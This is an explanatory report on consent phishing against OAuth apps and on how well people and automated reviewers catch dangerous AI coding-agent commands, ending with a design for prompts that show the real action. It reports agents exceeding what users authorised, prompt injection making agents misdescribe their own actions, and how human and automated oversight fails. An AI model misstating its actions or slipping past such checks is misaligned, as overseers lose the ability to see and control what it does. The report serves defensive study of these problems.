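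Attackers also combine consent phishing with phone calls, as they do with push requests. *Defending and Threat Hunting OAuth Consent Phishing* (2026), a guide from the security consultancy Security Risk Advisors, describes a campaign that began in late 2024 against companies that keep customer records in Salesforce. The callers posed as IT support and talked employees through authorising a malicious app, which they sometimes named "Data Loader" after a real Salesforce tool. The victims included Google, Cisco, Adidas and Qantas.

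It is hard to establish how often people accept a malicious app. A Security Risk Advisors guide cites a success rate above 50% for a campaign that targeted about 3,000 accounts with apps imitating DocuSign, Adobe and other brands. But those apps sent people on to fake login pages, and the guide doesn't define success, so the figure may reflect how many people were fooled by the login pages more than how many accepted the apps.

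### What people know about the access they have granted

People also lose track of apps they have approved. Balash, Wu and colleagues surveyed 432 Google users for *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2022), and 52% remembered giving at least one app access to their account. The researchers then asked 214 of them about the apps actually connected to their accounts, and 67% had at least one. The second group was smaller and had chosen to return, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

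After looking at their apps, the participants worried most about access to personal details such as their email address. They worried less about access to their mail, calendar or stored files, though that access could do far more harm. One explanation the researchers offer is that people extend their trust in Google to the apps connected to it. The Android users described earlier also misjudged permissions.

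It is risky to rely on people to correct a mistaken approval later, because someone who has forgotten about an app is unlikely to check whether it still needs access.

### Why a new password may leave the app connected

Someone who suspects an attack will probably change their password. Security Risk Advisors and the security company Huntress both warn that stolen OAuth tokens remain valid after a password reset. Microsoft's own documentation gives a more complicated answer, which depends on the kind of app, how the person signed in and who changed the password:

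| Event | App that runs on its developer's servers | Other app, after a login with a password | Other app, after a login without a password |
|---|---|---|---|
| The password expires | Keeps its refresh token | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| The user changes or resets the password | Keeps it | Loses it | Keeps it |
| An administrator resets it in the Azure portal | Keeps it | Loses it | Keeps it |
| An administrator resets it in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre | Loses it | Loses it | Loses it |
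| The user or an administrator revokes all refresh tokens | Loses it | Loses it | Loses it |

The first kind of app, which Microsoft calls a confidential client, can keep its own secret on its developer's servers. Many web services work this way, and an attacker can build an app that does too. An employee who changes their password may therefore leave the attacker connected. The last column applies to organisations that have moved to passkeys. The employee didn't use the password to sign in, so changing it doesn't affect the token.

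Google cuts off more apps when a user changes their password. It revokes the access and refresh tokens of apps that can read the user's mail, except scripts built with Google's own Apps Script, according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. An app with access only to the calendar stays connected, according to *Why do Google accounts with calendar scopes aren't turning invalid*, a help page from Nylas, a company that links apps to email and calendars.

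Changing the password is still worthwhile in case the attacker has the old one, but the organisation also has to revoke the app's access directly.

### Signing in an attacker's device with a code

Typing a password on a television or printer is awkward, so OAuth offers another way to connect such devices. The device shows a short code, which its owner enters on a web page on a phone or laptop. After the owner signs in there, the device receives the tokens. Microsoft acknowledges that the session that asked for access is "not strongly bound to the user's original context", so the device and the person entering the code could each be anywhere.

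In device-code phishing, the attacker's computer takes the place of the television. Victims of the 2026 campaigns clicked a link in an email and saw what looked like a document service. The page showed a code and a button marked "Continue to Microsoft". In the cases Huntress examined, the button opened Microsoft's real page. Victims entered the code there, plus a password and second factor if they weren't already signed in. The attacker's computer then received tokens for the account.

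Device-code phishing exploits routine verification more than consent. Victims think they are proving their identity to open a document and don't expect to be giving anyone access. Services often ask people to copy codes, and number matching may make the request feel even more normal.

The technique began with targeted attacks. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group that had used it since August 2024 against targets including governments, defence organisations and energy organisations, with lures that resembled WhatsApp, Signal and Microsoft Teams. Security Risk Advisors calls the group Russia-aligned.

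A device code expires after 15 minutes, so when attackers put the code in the email, the attack failed if the victim opened the message too late. In the 2026 campaigns, the attackers' page requested a new code only when the victim arrived. Microsoft links this automation to a higher success rate than in earlier device-code attacks, but gives no figure.

Criminals can now rent a complete device-code phishing operation from EvilTokens, a service that first posted publicly on Telegram on 16 February 2026. Huntress saw the first victim three days later. Within five weeks of that post, Huntress had traced attacks on more than 340 organisations in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Germany, including law firms and construction companies. No two of the phishing emails it found were identical, which suggests that the attackers used AI or other automation to write them. Huntress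 sees only part of the market, so the real number of victims was probably higher.

Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reports that device-code phishing rose 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. It gives no totals, so the percentage may look large because the starting number was low. The attacks continued after EvilTokens. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* (2026) describes a second wave that began on 13 April from a different hosting provider, with 113 successful logins in one 48-hour period. The pace had slowed by July, when Huntress recorded 26 critical incidents in just over three weeks.

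The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026), a public warning from 21 May, covers a competing service that first appeared in April. Kali365 gives less technical criminals AI-generated lures, ready-made campaigns and a dashboard for tracking their targets. The FBI advises organisations to block device-code logins except where the business needs them. It suggests first checking who uses them and, if a full block isn't possible, exempting emergency accounts so that the rule can't lock administrators out.

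Most organisations can limit device-code logins with little disruption. According to Security Risk Advisors, these logins are rare outside meeting-room equipment and command-line tools. Microsoft began introducing a default policy to limit them in February 2025, but the consultancy recommends checking that the policy is active and covers the right accounts.

Blocking the method also works for longer than blocking particular attackers. Huntress blocked logins from the hosting service behind the first wave and, according to CyberScoop, sent a policy update to 60,000 organisations' Microsoft systems. Less than a month later, the second wave was coming from somewhere else.

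A password change may work better against these attacks than against a malicious web app. Cisco Talos' *ARToken* examines a phishing panel related to EvilTokens. The panel's settings indicate that its developers expect a password reset to revoke ordinary refresh tokens. To keep access, the attacker has to obtain a more powerful token that survives the reset. In some attacks Microsoft studied, the attackers registered their own device for this purpose within ten minutes, so the victim had little time to react.

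### Abuse of apps that are already approved

Providers approve some apps in advance, including tools they make themselves. An attacker who can connect through one of these doesn't need the user to approve a consent screen.

In a December 2025 attack known as ConsentFix, attackers used a phishing page to persuade the victim to copy a web address from the browser and paste it into the page. The address contained an authorization code for Azure CLI, Microsoft's command-line tool for managing its cloud services. According to Security Risk Advisors, the attack avoided organisations' rules for third-party apps because Azure CLI belongs to Microsoft.

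ConsentFix, like device-code phishing, exploits people's readiness to complete routine verification steps more than their readiness to grant consent. The victim sees what looks like another login step, with no new app to approve and no list of permissions. A clearer consent screen would not stop either attack, nor would a rule that only verified publishers can request access.

An attacker can also steal tokens from a legitimate app that customers have approved. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Salesloft Drift, a sales tool that companies had connected to Salesforce, and used them to reach more than 700 customers' Salesforce systems. They searched support cases for passwords and access keys. The affected companies included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and other security firms.

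Nobody at those companies saw a prompt during the attack. They had approved a legitimate business's app, and checking the consent screen more carefully would not have revealed that someone would later steal its tokens. They could have limited the data the app could reach and disconnected it once they no longer needed it. Security Risk Advisors therefore recommends keeping a list of connected apps, with the scopes and business reason for each, and disconnecting those that nobody uses.

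### What an administrator can restrict

An administrator can stop many malicious apps before an employee has to judge them. The main choices are who may approve an app, which scopes and publishers they may accept, and who reviews all other requests.

**Who may approve an app.** The strictest policy lets only administrators approve apps. CISA's baseline requires this for third-party apps, according to Maester, a tool for checking Microsoft security settings. Microsoft recommends letting employees approve selected permissions for apps from verified publishers. CISA's rule gives attackers fewer people to deceive, but administrators have to review even a harmless request for someone's name and email address.

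Microsoft has gradually tightened its default limits on which permissions employees may grant to third-party apps. Microsoft (2025) first scheduled a change for July and August of that year that required administrators to approve third-party apps that access files and sites. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) extended the rule to mail, calendars, chats and meetings that autumn. In a May notice, Microsoft (2026) added eight permissions covering contacts, tasks and lists of people, a change due to finish by early July. By Topedia's count, the default now blocks employees from granting 36 permissions.

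Employees can still connect popular mail programs themselves, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird. The list also omits some dangerous permissions. Microsoft's policy lets employees grant any permission that isn't on the list and doesn't otherwise need an administrator, including permission to send mail in the user's name. An app with that permission could send phishing emails to the employee's colleagues from a trusted address.

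Google leaves more for its business customers to configure. By default, employees can connect any third-party app, which can then request any data the administrator hasn't restricted. Administrators can limit apps to a person's name, email address and profile picture, or block every app they haven't approved. They can also restrict a list of high-risk scopes, including those for reading and sending Gmail messages and reading files in Drive.

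| | Microsoft's default | Google Workspace's default |
|---|---|---|
| Can employees connect an app themselves? | Yes, unless it needs one of 36 permissions | Yes |
| Who can let an app read mail? | An administrator, except for popular mail programs | The employee |
| What happens to connected apps if the administrator tightens the rules? | They keep their access | They lose access to a newly restricted service unless the administrator has trusted them |

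The last row matters for an organisation that tightens its rules after years of letting employees approve apps freely. In Microsoft's system, a malicious app that an employee has already approved keeps working under the new policy, so the administrator has to review old approvals separately. In Google's system, restricting a service such as Gmail removes unapproved apps at once, but may also break tools that people rely on.

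Microsoft's new defaults don't replace an organisation's own custom policy, even if that policy is weaker. One outdated Microsoft help page also still describes a default that lets employees give an app access to their mailbox. Administrators should check the actual setting rather than assume the newest default applies.

Organisations can limit which publishers' apps employees may approve. Microsoft and Google run programmes for verifying apps or their developers. Microsoft can also stop employees from approving an app that looks risky, such as a newly registered app that is open to any organisation and comes from an unverified publisher. This would block many apps that an attacker set up for a single campaign.

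Verification is weaker evidence about an established app. It can help confirm who made the app, but it can't guarantee that the developer will protect the app's tokens, as Salesloft's customers learned. Google also notes that many well-known apps may be unverified, so a missing badge doesn't prove that an app is malicious, and a rule that allows only verified apps will block some legitimate ones.

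Employees who can't approve an app themselves need a way to request it. In Microsoft's system, they can send a request from the consent screen, and reviewers see the app's publisher, the scopes requested and who asked. Requests expire after 30 days by default. Security Risk Advisors recommends assigning reviews to a small, trained group rather than to everyone with full administrator rights. Google has a similar list of pending requests, which administrators can allow or dismiss.

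### Whether review moves the fatigue to administrators

When administrators review apps, a few people make the decisions that many employees would otherwise make. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who each connect three apps a year, mostly from the same 100. Without review, the employees make 3,000 decisions a year. If one administrator's approval covers everyone, the administrators make about 100, or two a week. That gives them time to look up each app's developer and ask the employee why they need the app.

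Redmond (2025) argues in *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* that "one-time administrator approval is no hardship" for apps that need access to an organisation's files. That seems right for a company that uses a stable set of apps, but less convincing for a university or a large company whose departments choose their own software.

Reviewers can also see several requests for the same app, according to a Microsoft help page. Each scope that Microsoft adds to its list sends administrators more requests, so a to-do app that an employee could approve in May 2026 may now need a review. If most requests are harmless, reviewers face the conditions under which people stop reading warnings, and the research on habituation gives no reason to think that administrators are immune.

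Delays in approving apps may also lead employees to get round the rules. When organisations restrict consent, Microsoft advises them to limit the burden on support staff and administrators, and to prevent people from using unmanaged accounts in outside apps. If an employee forwards work files to a personal account and connects the app there, the app avoids review and the organisation cannot see or revoke its access.

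A reviewer's mistake can also do more damage than an employee's, because an employee who approves a malicious app normally exposes the data they can reach, while an administrator may approve it for everyone. In Google's system, a decision on a request applies to all users in that part of the organisation. Administrators are also valuable targets because Microsoft lets some of them grant permissions that ordinary employees can't. An attacker who persuades one of them to accept a consent screen doesn't need to go through the review queue.

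There is little evidence on how carefully administrators read these requests. Help-desk staff are the nearest comparison, but administrators have nobody waiting on the phone, so they can investigate before they answer. They lose that advantage if the organisation judges them by how quickly they clear the queue.

It is probably best to review fewer requests and review them properly. Employees can approve low-risk scopes from verified publishers without review, and administrators can block device-code logins and other rarely used methods. That leaves reviewers with requests to read mail, open files, send messages or publish software. An organisation can check its records for signs of reviewer fatigue. If reviewers approve nearly every request within a minute of opening it, taking the decision away from employees has probably achieved very little.

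## Measuring whether people notice a dangerous agent request

It is easier to study how carefully people read an AI agent's permission prompts than how carefully administrators review apps, because coding agents show prompts so often that researchers can plant a dangerous one and count how many people refuse it. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses.

### A session with a coding agent

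In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can usually read and search the project's files without approval. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page, it needs the developer's approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network.

Claude Code shows a prompt when an action looks dangerous, when it can't fully work out what a command will do, and when a command combines certain harmless steps. For example, the agent can move to another folder or view a project's history with Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, without approval. A command that does both needs approval because Git may run scripts stored in the new folder. The rule is sensible, but it adds prompts for actions that are usually harmless.

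Anthropic gives the example of a command that runs a project's tests. The developer sees the description "Run the test suite", the command itself and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The prompt offers up to four answers:

- approve the command once
- approve it and stop asking about commands of that kind
- approve it and switch to auto mode, in which an automated reviewer (a separate model) decides instead of the user
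- refuse it

Three of the four let the command run. The second also saves an allow-rule, which lets a class of actions run without a prompt. For shell commands, the rule also applies to future sessions in the same project. If the developer refuses, the agent stops work unless they type a reason, which it reads before continuing. Approving takes one key, so it is nearly always the quickest way to continue the work.

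Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, so fewer people now see these prompts all day. Anthropic collected its main figures on human review before this change.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

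The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
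| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous. If either could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943, six more than the automated reviewer alone. A person who saw only a few difficult cases might do better than these testers, who saw the dangerous command among many routine ones.

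Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The habituation experiments described earlier would lead us to expect this decline. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

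Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue from the session itself can't explain most of those approvals. The testers may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their own work, or they may have thought their job was to finish the coding task and the prompts were a formality.

The test environment may have made the participants less careful. They weren't working on their own code, and a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Some may have assumed that a paid study wouldn't let them do any damage. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The participants' level of experience is unclear too, since Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article but developers in its chart caption.

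Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, which makes the 143 refusals harder to interpret. If testers refused 3% of all prompts regardless of content, about 32 would have refused the dangerous one by chance. The article also doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it also sells the automated reviewer and published the results a week before making auto mode the default on several plans. With more than a thousand testers, random variation would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap. The choice of commands and the test conditions might explain part of it.

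Anthropic's other results are less one-sided. In an earlier test, the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its users authorised. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so developers do stop some dangerous actions in their own work. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the automated reviewer was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

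Anthropic examined user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose different modes may do different kinds of work, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of human review. But the results suggest that manual approval lets some serious mistakes through in ordinary use.

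### A game in which a third of commands are threats

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across about 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 plays, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

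How often they missed a threat depended on its type:

| Type of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes, such as adding a task that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task, such as reading stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players did worse when a threat looked like routine work. Three of the game's commands ran project scripts with familiar names but harmful contents. Players approved these commands 52.5% of the time, even though the agent's log showed the contents just above the prompt. They approved 28.4% of the other attacks that tried to send data out or run hostile code. Many players probably judged the commands by name without reading the log.

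Some players got a high catch rate by refusing almost everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players refused one ordinary command, which deletes old build files, 45% of the time. At work, someone that suspicious would constantly interrupt the agent and would probably soon turn the prompts off.

Miss rates also rose towards the end of the game. Wauters notes that this could reflect fatigue or players rushing as the clock ran out.

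About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew to look for them. Anthropic's testers had no such warning and saw one dangerous command per session. For a tester who had already seen 50 prompts, that command made up less than 2% of the prompts seen.

### Why people miss rare threats

People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

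*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people could tell them from other items about as well as when they were more common (their "sensitivity"), but needed more evidence before they would report one (their "criterion").

A simple model shows how much the criterion could matter for permission prompts. Suppose that each command gives the reader some level of suspicion, which follows a bell curve. Dangerous commands score higher on average, by 0.78 standard deviations, but the two curves overlap. The reader refuses any command above a certain threshold:

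| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average safe command | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.88 | 13.6% | 3% |
| 0.37 | 66% | 36% |

The first row combines the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment with the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. The second row matches the game's catch rate. In this model, the same person could produce both results without getting any better at recognising danger, just by becoming much more willing to refuse. They would then turn down more than a third of safe commands. The game's published totals don't include the share of all safe commands that players refused, so they can't confirm the model.

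*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* explains the effect differently, proposing that people disengage from a search more often when they seldom find anything. If so, a developer might miss a bad command because they were thinking about the code.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested what happens when targets seem more common. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with known targets helped the students find more of the targets in the ordinary displays. A later experiment suggested that the added displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback after each one was not enough to explain the improvement. Eye tracking suggested that people directed their searches better,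 with no change in the criterion. The mechanism is therefore unsettled, but the experiments support the idea that people find more targets when they expect targets to be more common.

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, so experienced developers may be susceptible too. The effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Developers get similar feedback when they approve a command and the work continues without trouble. But a harmful approval may also show no immediate sign, so they can miss a danger without finding out, and the next prompt seems a little safer.

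Rarity probably explains only part of the gap between the game and Anthropic's experiment. It raised misses by 23 percentage points in the original search experiment, but the gap between the two agent studies is more than 50 points. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish and weren't told to watch for danger, whereas people in search experiments know what they are looking for and have nothing else to do.

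Another simulation found much higher detection than Anthropic did. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions under different systems. Those who reviewed the actions one by one approved 96 of 238 requests that went beyond the agent's task (40.3%) and refused about 60%, close to the rate in the game.

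The three studies used different people, commands and screens, so comparing them can't show how much difference the rarity of dangerous commands made. That would take an experiment that changed only the share of dangerous commands. None of the three results gives the catch rate for developers working on their own code, and the game's rate is probably higher than the rate in ordinary work. Phishing research has the same difficulty, and *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* gives two reasons: people become more suspicious when they know a study's aim, and an even mix of phishing and genuine emails is far from what they normally receive.

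### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. These groups overlap slightly. A third said they had become less careful over time.

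One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. These practitioners described a decline over weeks or months of use, whereas Anthropic's experiment found one within single sessions.

The survey probably overstates how careful people are, because self-reports tend to exaggerate caution. Salerno and colleagues also recruited partly through Reddit and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views about agents. Even so, fewer than half of respondents said they read the requests carefully.

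Careful reading doesn't guarantee understanding, either. In the same survey, 62.6% said they sometimes doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

Many developers check requests more carefully when they look risky. About 77% said they do so when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. This is a reasonable way to handle many prompts if the danger is visible at a glance. The game's players caught most of the obviously destructive commands but approved about half of the harmful scripts with familiar names. Anthropic's testers missed even commands the company considered clearly dangerous, possibly because many testers did not look at all.

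Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without much scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the finished code might not reveal that the agent had read a secret key or deleted a file outside the project.

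Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, so this correlation doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that warning developers about the risks will make them read each request.

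### Approval and bypass rates in Claude Code

Usage records come from people doing their own work, so they avoid the problems of surveys and staged experiments. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's previous article.

But many actions never produce a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so they may permit far more than users realise.

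The 97% therefore covers only the requests that users still see. Users approve nearly all of these, even though the most trusting users have turned the prompts off and allow-rules have removed many of the most routine requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) helps explain why people turn prompts off. The paper analysed 290 reports and linked 80 to automatic approval. Users accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The paper also linked 31 reports to prompts that gave too little information, often because they showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

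People who use automatic approval may still be watching what the agent does. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

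Interrupting is a weaker safeguard against actions that can't be undone. A person can stop an agent that is editing the wrong file and restore the old version, but can't take back a message the agent has already sent to a customer. Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with safety. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much.

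### Why plans get more scrutiny than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of permission prompts, partly because the two kinds of rejection mean different things. The button for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell the agent what to change. A developer may choose it because they want a different design or have thought of another requirement. The 39% therefore includes many ordinary requests for revision and doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans.

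Plans are also easier to judge than single commands. A developer can compare a plan with what they wanted without knowing every command needed to carry it out. To judge a single command, they have to work out its effects and how it fits into the task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang et al., 2026) reviewed 59 papers and 21 commercial systems and found that plans and displays of file changes give users the most information. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

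Timing also helps, because a plan arrives before the work begins, when the developer is still thinking about the goal. A command interrupts work already under way, and refusing it may hold up a nearly finished task. Users often ask for a plan because they want to review the approach, whereas permission prompts appear whether users want them or not.

Research on rarity suggests a further reason, which is that a developer who wants to change two plans in five learns that plans are worth reading, while someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands learns that commands aren't. These explanations all fit the data, but we can't tell from Anthropic's figures how much each contributes.

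Reviewing plans isn't a complete safeguard, even when users pay closer attention to them. An agent can carry out a sound plan with a dangerous command, and it may read hostile text after the user has approved the plan.

### What a 97% approval rate can prove

An approval rate doesn't show how many of the approved requests should have been refused. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous, and its users refuse 300 (3%) and approve 9,700. If they catch 13.6% of the dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's experiment, about 1.4 of the 300 refusals stop a dangerous action. The other 8.6 dangerous requests are among the 9,700 approvals.

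The remaining refusals may still be reasonable. A user may refuse a safe command because it is slow, because the agent has misunderstood the task or because they would rather do that step themselves. But fewer than one refusal in 200 prevents serious harm, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of safety.

Reviewers of very different quality can have similar approval rates:

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Dangerous requests caught, out of 10 | Safe requests refused, out of 9,990 |
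|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses only the dangerous requests | 99.9% | 10 | 0 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 97% | 0.3 | 299.7 |
| Has the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment | 97% | 1.4 | 298.6 |
| Catches every danger and also refuses 290 safe requests | 97% | 10 | 290 |

The best reviewer in the table approves 99.9% of requests, more than the one who refuses at random. When nearly all requests are safe, an attentive person should approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The approval rate would prove that people had missed dangerous requests only if more than 3% of requests were dangerous, because there would then be more dangerous requests than the 300 refusals.

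The figure of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption, but dangerous requests are probably rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These included ordinary actions such as emailing a customer, so the dangerous share is probably smaller. Anthropic estimated the 0.8% figure by having a model classify the actions, and could not always see their context.

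An approval rate also wouldn't reveal growing fatigue. If the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, as it did in Anthropic's experiment, people would catch 0.5 out of 10 dangerous requests instead of 1.7. If they refused as many safe requests as before, the approval rate would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice in the records.

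## Making an agent's request show what will actually run

Careful reading protects a developer only if the permission prompt describes the action accurately. If it doesn't, a developer who reads every word can still approve an action they would have rejected.

### When the agent describes its own action

The agent usually writes the short description shown beside a command in a permission prompt, so prompt injection can distort both.

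Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* and Wiz's *GhostApproval* showed in 2025 and 2026 that prompts in several coding agents could misstate the action the user was asked to approve.

This failure is separate from inattention, so training people to concentrate, or showing them fewer prompts, does nothing about it.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested how an agent's description of its action affects approval. They asked 15 language models to approve or refuse requests, each in a separate session to rule out fatigue. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when trusted software wrote the prompt from the real action.

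In one test, the description of an agent's email left out an extra recipient. All 15 models approved the email when given only the description, and all 15 refused it when the prompt listed both recipients. Models are a poor guide to how often people would notice an extra recipient, but a person reading the same description couldn't have known about it either.

Descriptions can also be incomplete when no attacker is involved. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) ran Claude Code 20 times on a harmless task, and in two runs the agent's description didn't name the file that the command touched. Wang checked this with automatic word matching, so it isn't clear that the omissions would have misled anyone.

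Showing the command beside the description helps only people who understand the command, and the command may run a script whose contents don't appear in the prompt.

### The four conditions of consent integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, named the property that these prompts lack. Consent integrity means that the action a person is shown and approves is exactly the action that runs. Weng's definition, published in June 2026, sets four conditions for every action with serious consequences:

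1. A trusted component outside the agent, called the mediator, writes the prompt from the real action and not from the agent's description.
2. The prompt includes every fact that matters for security. These facts include where the action sends data, whether it runs code from the internet, whether it reads passwords or keys, whether it destroys anything permanently, whether it gains higher privileges, and whether it changes files outside the project.
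3. The prompt and the person's answer travel over a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer by itself.
4. The approval applies only to that exact action, so the agent can't use it to run a different one.

A system needs all four. If the approval isn't tied to one action, an agent can get consent for a harmless command and then run something else. If the agent can write to the channel, it can display its own version of the prompt or press "approve" itself.

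Weng concedes that no real system can fully meet the second condition, because no software can work out everything that every program will do. This limit applies, for example, to a compiled program that arrives without its source code. Weng therefore proposes a weaker version that a real system could meet. The mediator reports every relevant fact it can reliably extract, and if it can't classify something, it marks it as uninspectable or high-risk. It may report that it can't explain an action, but it must never present a dangerous action as safe.

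Consent integrity covers the prompt's accuracy but not the person's understanding of it. A developer may see an accurate list of effects and still not realise why one is dangerous.

### Signatures, wallets and bank payments

The idea comes from digital signatures. When someone signs an electronic document, the computer signs the file's data, but the person reads what the screen shows. If the two differ, the person may sign terms they never saw. Security engineers call the remedy "what you see is what you sign", meaning that the display must match the signed data.

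Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to a person's cryptocurrency, apply the same rule. The computer prepares a payment, and the device shows the details on its own screen before the owner confirms. Malicious software could show a false amount on the computer's screen, but it can't change what the device displays.

European payment rules have a similar requirement, called dynamic linking. The code that authorises an online payment must be tied to the amount and the recipient, and the payer must see both. If either changes, the code stops working. Kodathala and colleagues use this as a model for approving an agent's actions.

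Weng gives two reasons why agents are harder to handle than wallets. First, the agent that writes the summary may itself be under attack, so a separate component has to observe the action. Second, the action is harder to explain. Most people can check an amount and a recipient, but software may have to decode a shell command and read several files before it can tell the user what the command will do.

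### One harmless command, step by step

Suppose a manager asks an agent to total last month's sales and upload the result to the company's reporting server. The agent writes a short script and tries to run it. In Weng's design, this happens next:

1. The operating system prevents the agent from running the command directly, so the request goes to the mediator.
2. The mediator examines the command itself. It removes any padding that has no effect and decodes any encoded parts, though this command has neither.
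3. Because the command runs a script, the mediator checks the script as well. It analysed the script when the agent wrote it, so it can reuse that result. The script reads a sales file and sends data to the reporting server.
4. Sending data over the network is one of the facts that a person must see, so the mediator displays a prompt that names the server and shows the command. If the agent's own description appears, the mediator labels it as untrusted.
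5. The manager recognises the server and approves. The mediator stores a cryptographic hash of the action, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the action changes.
6. Just before the action runs, the mediator calculates the fingerprint again. If it matches, the upload goes ahead. If the agent has substituted another action, the mediator refuses it.

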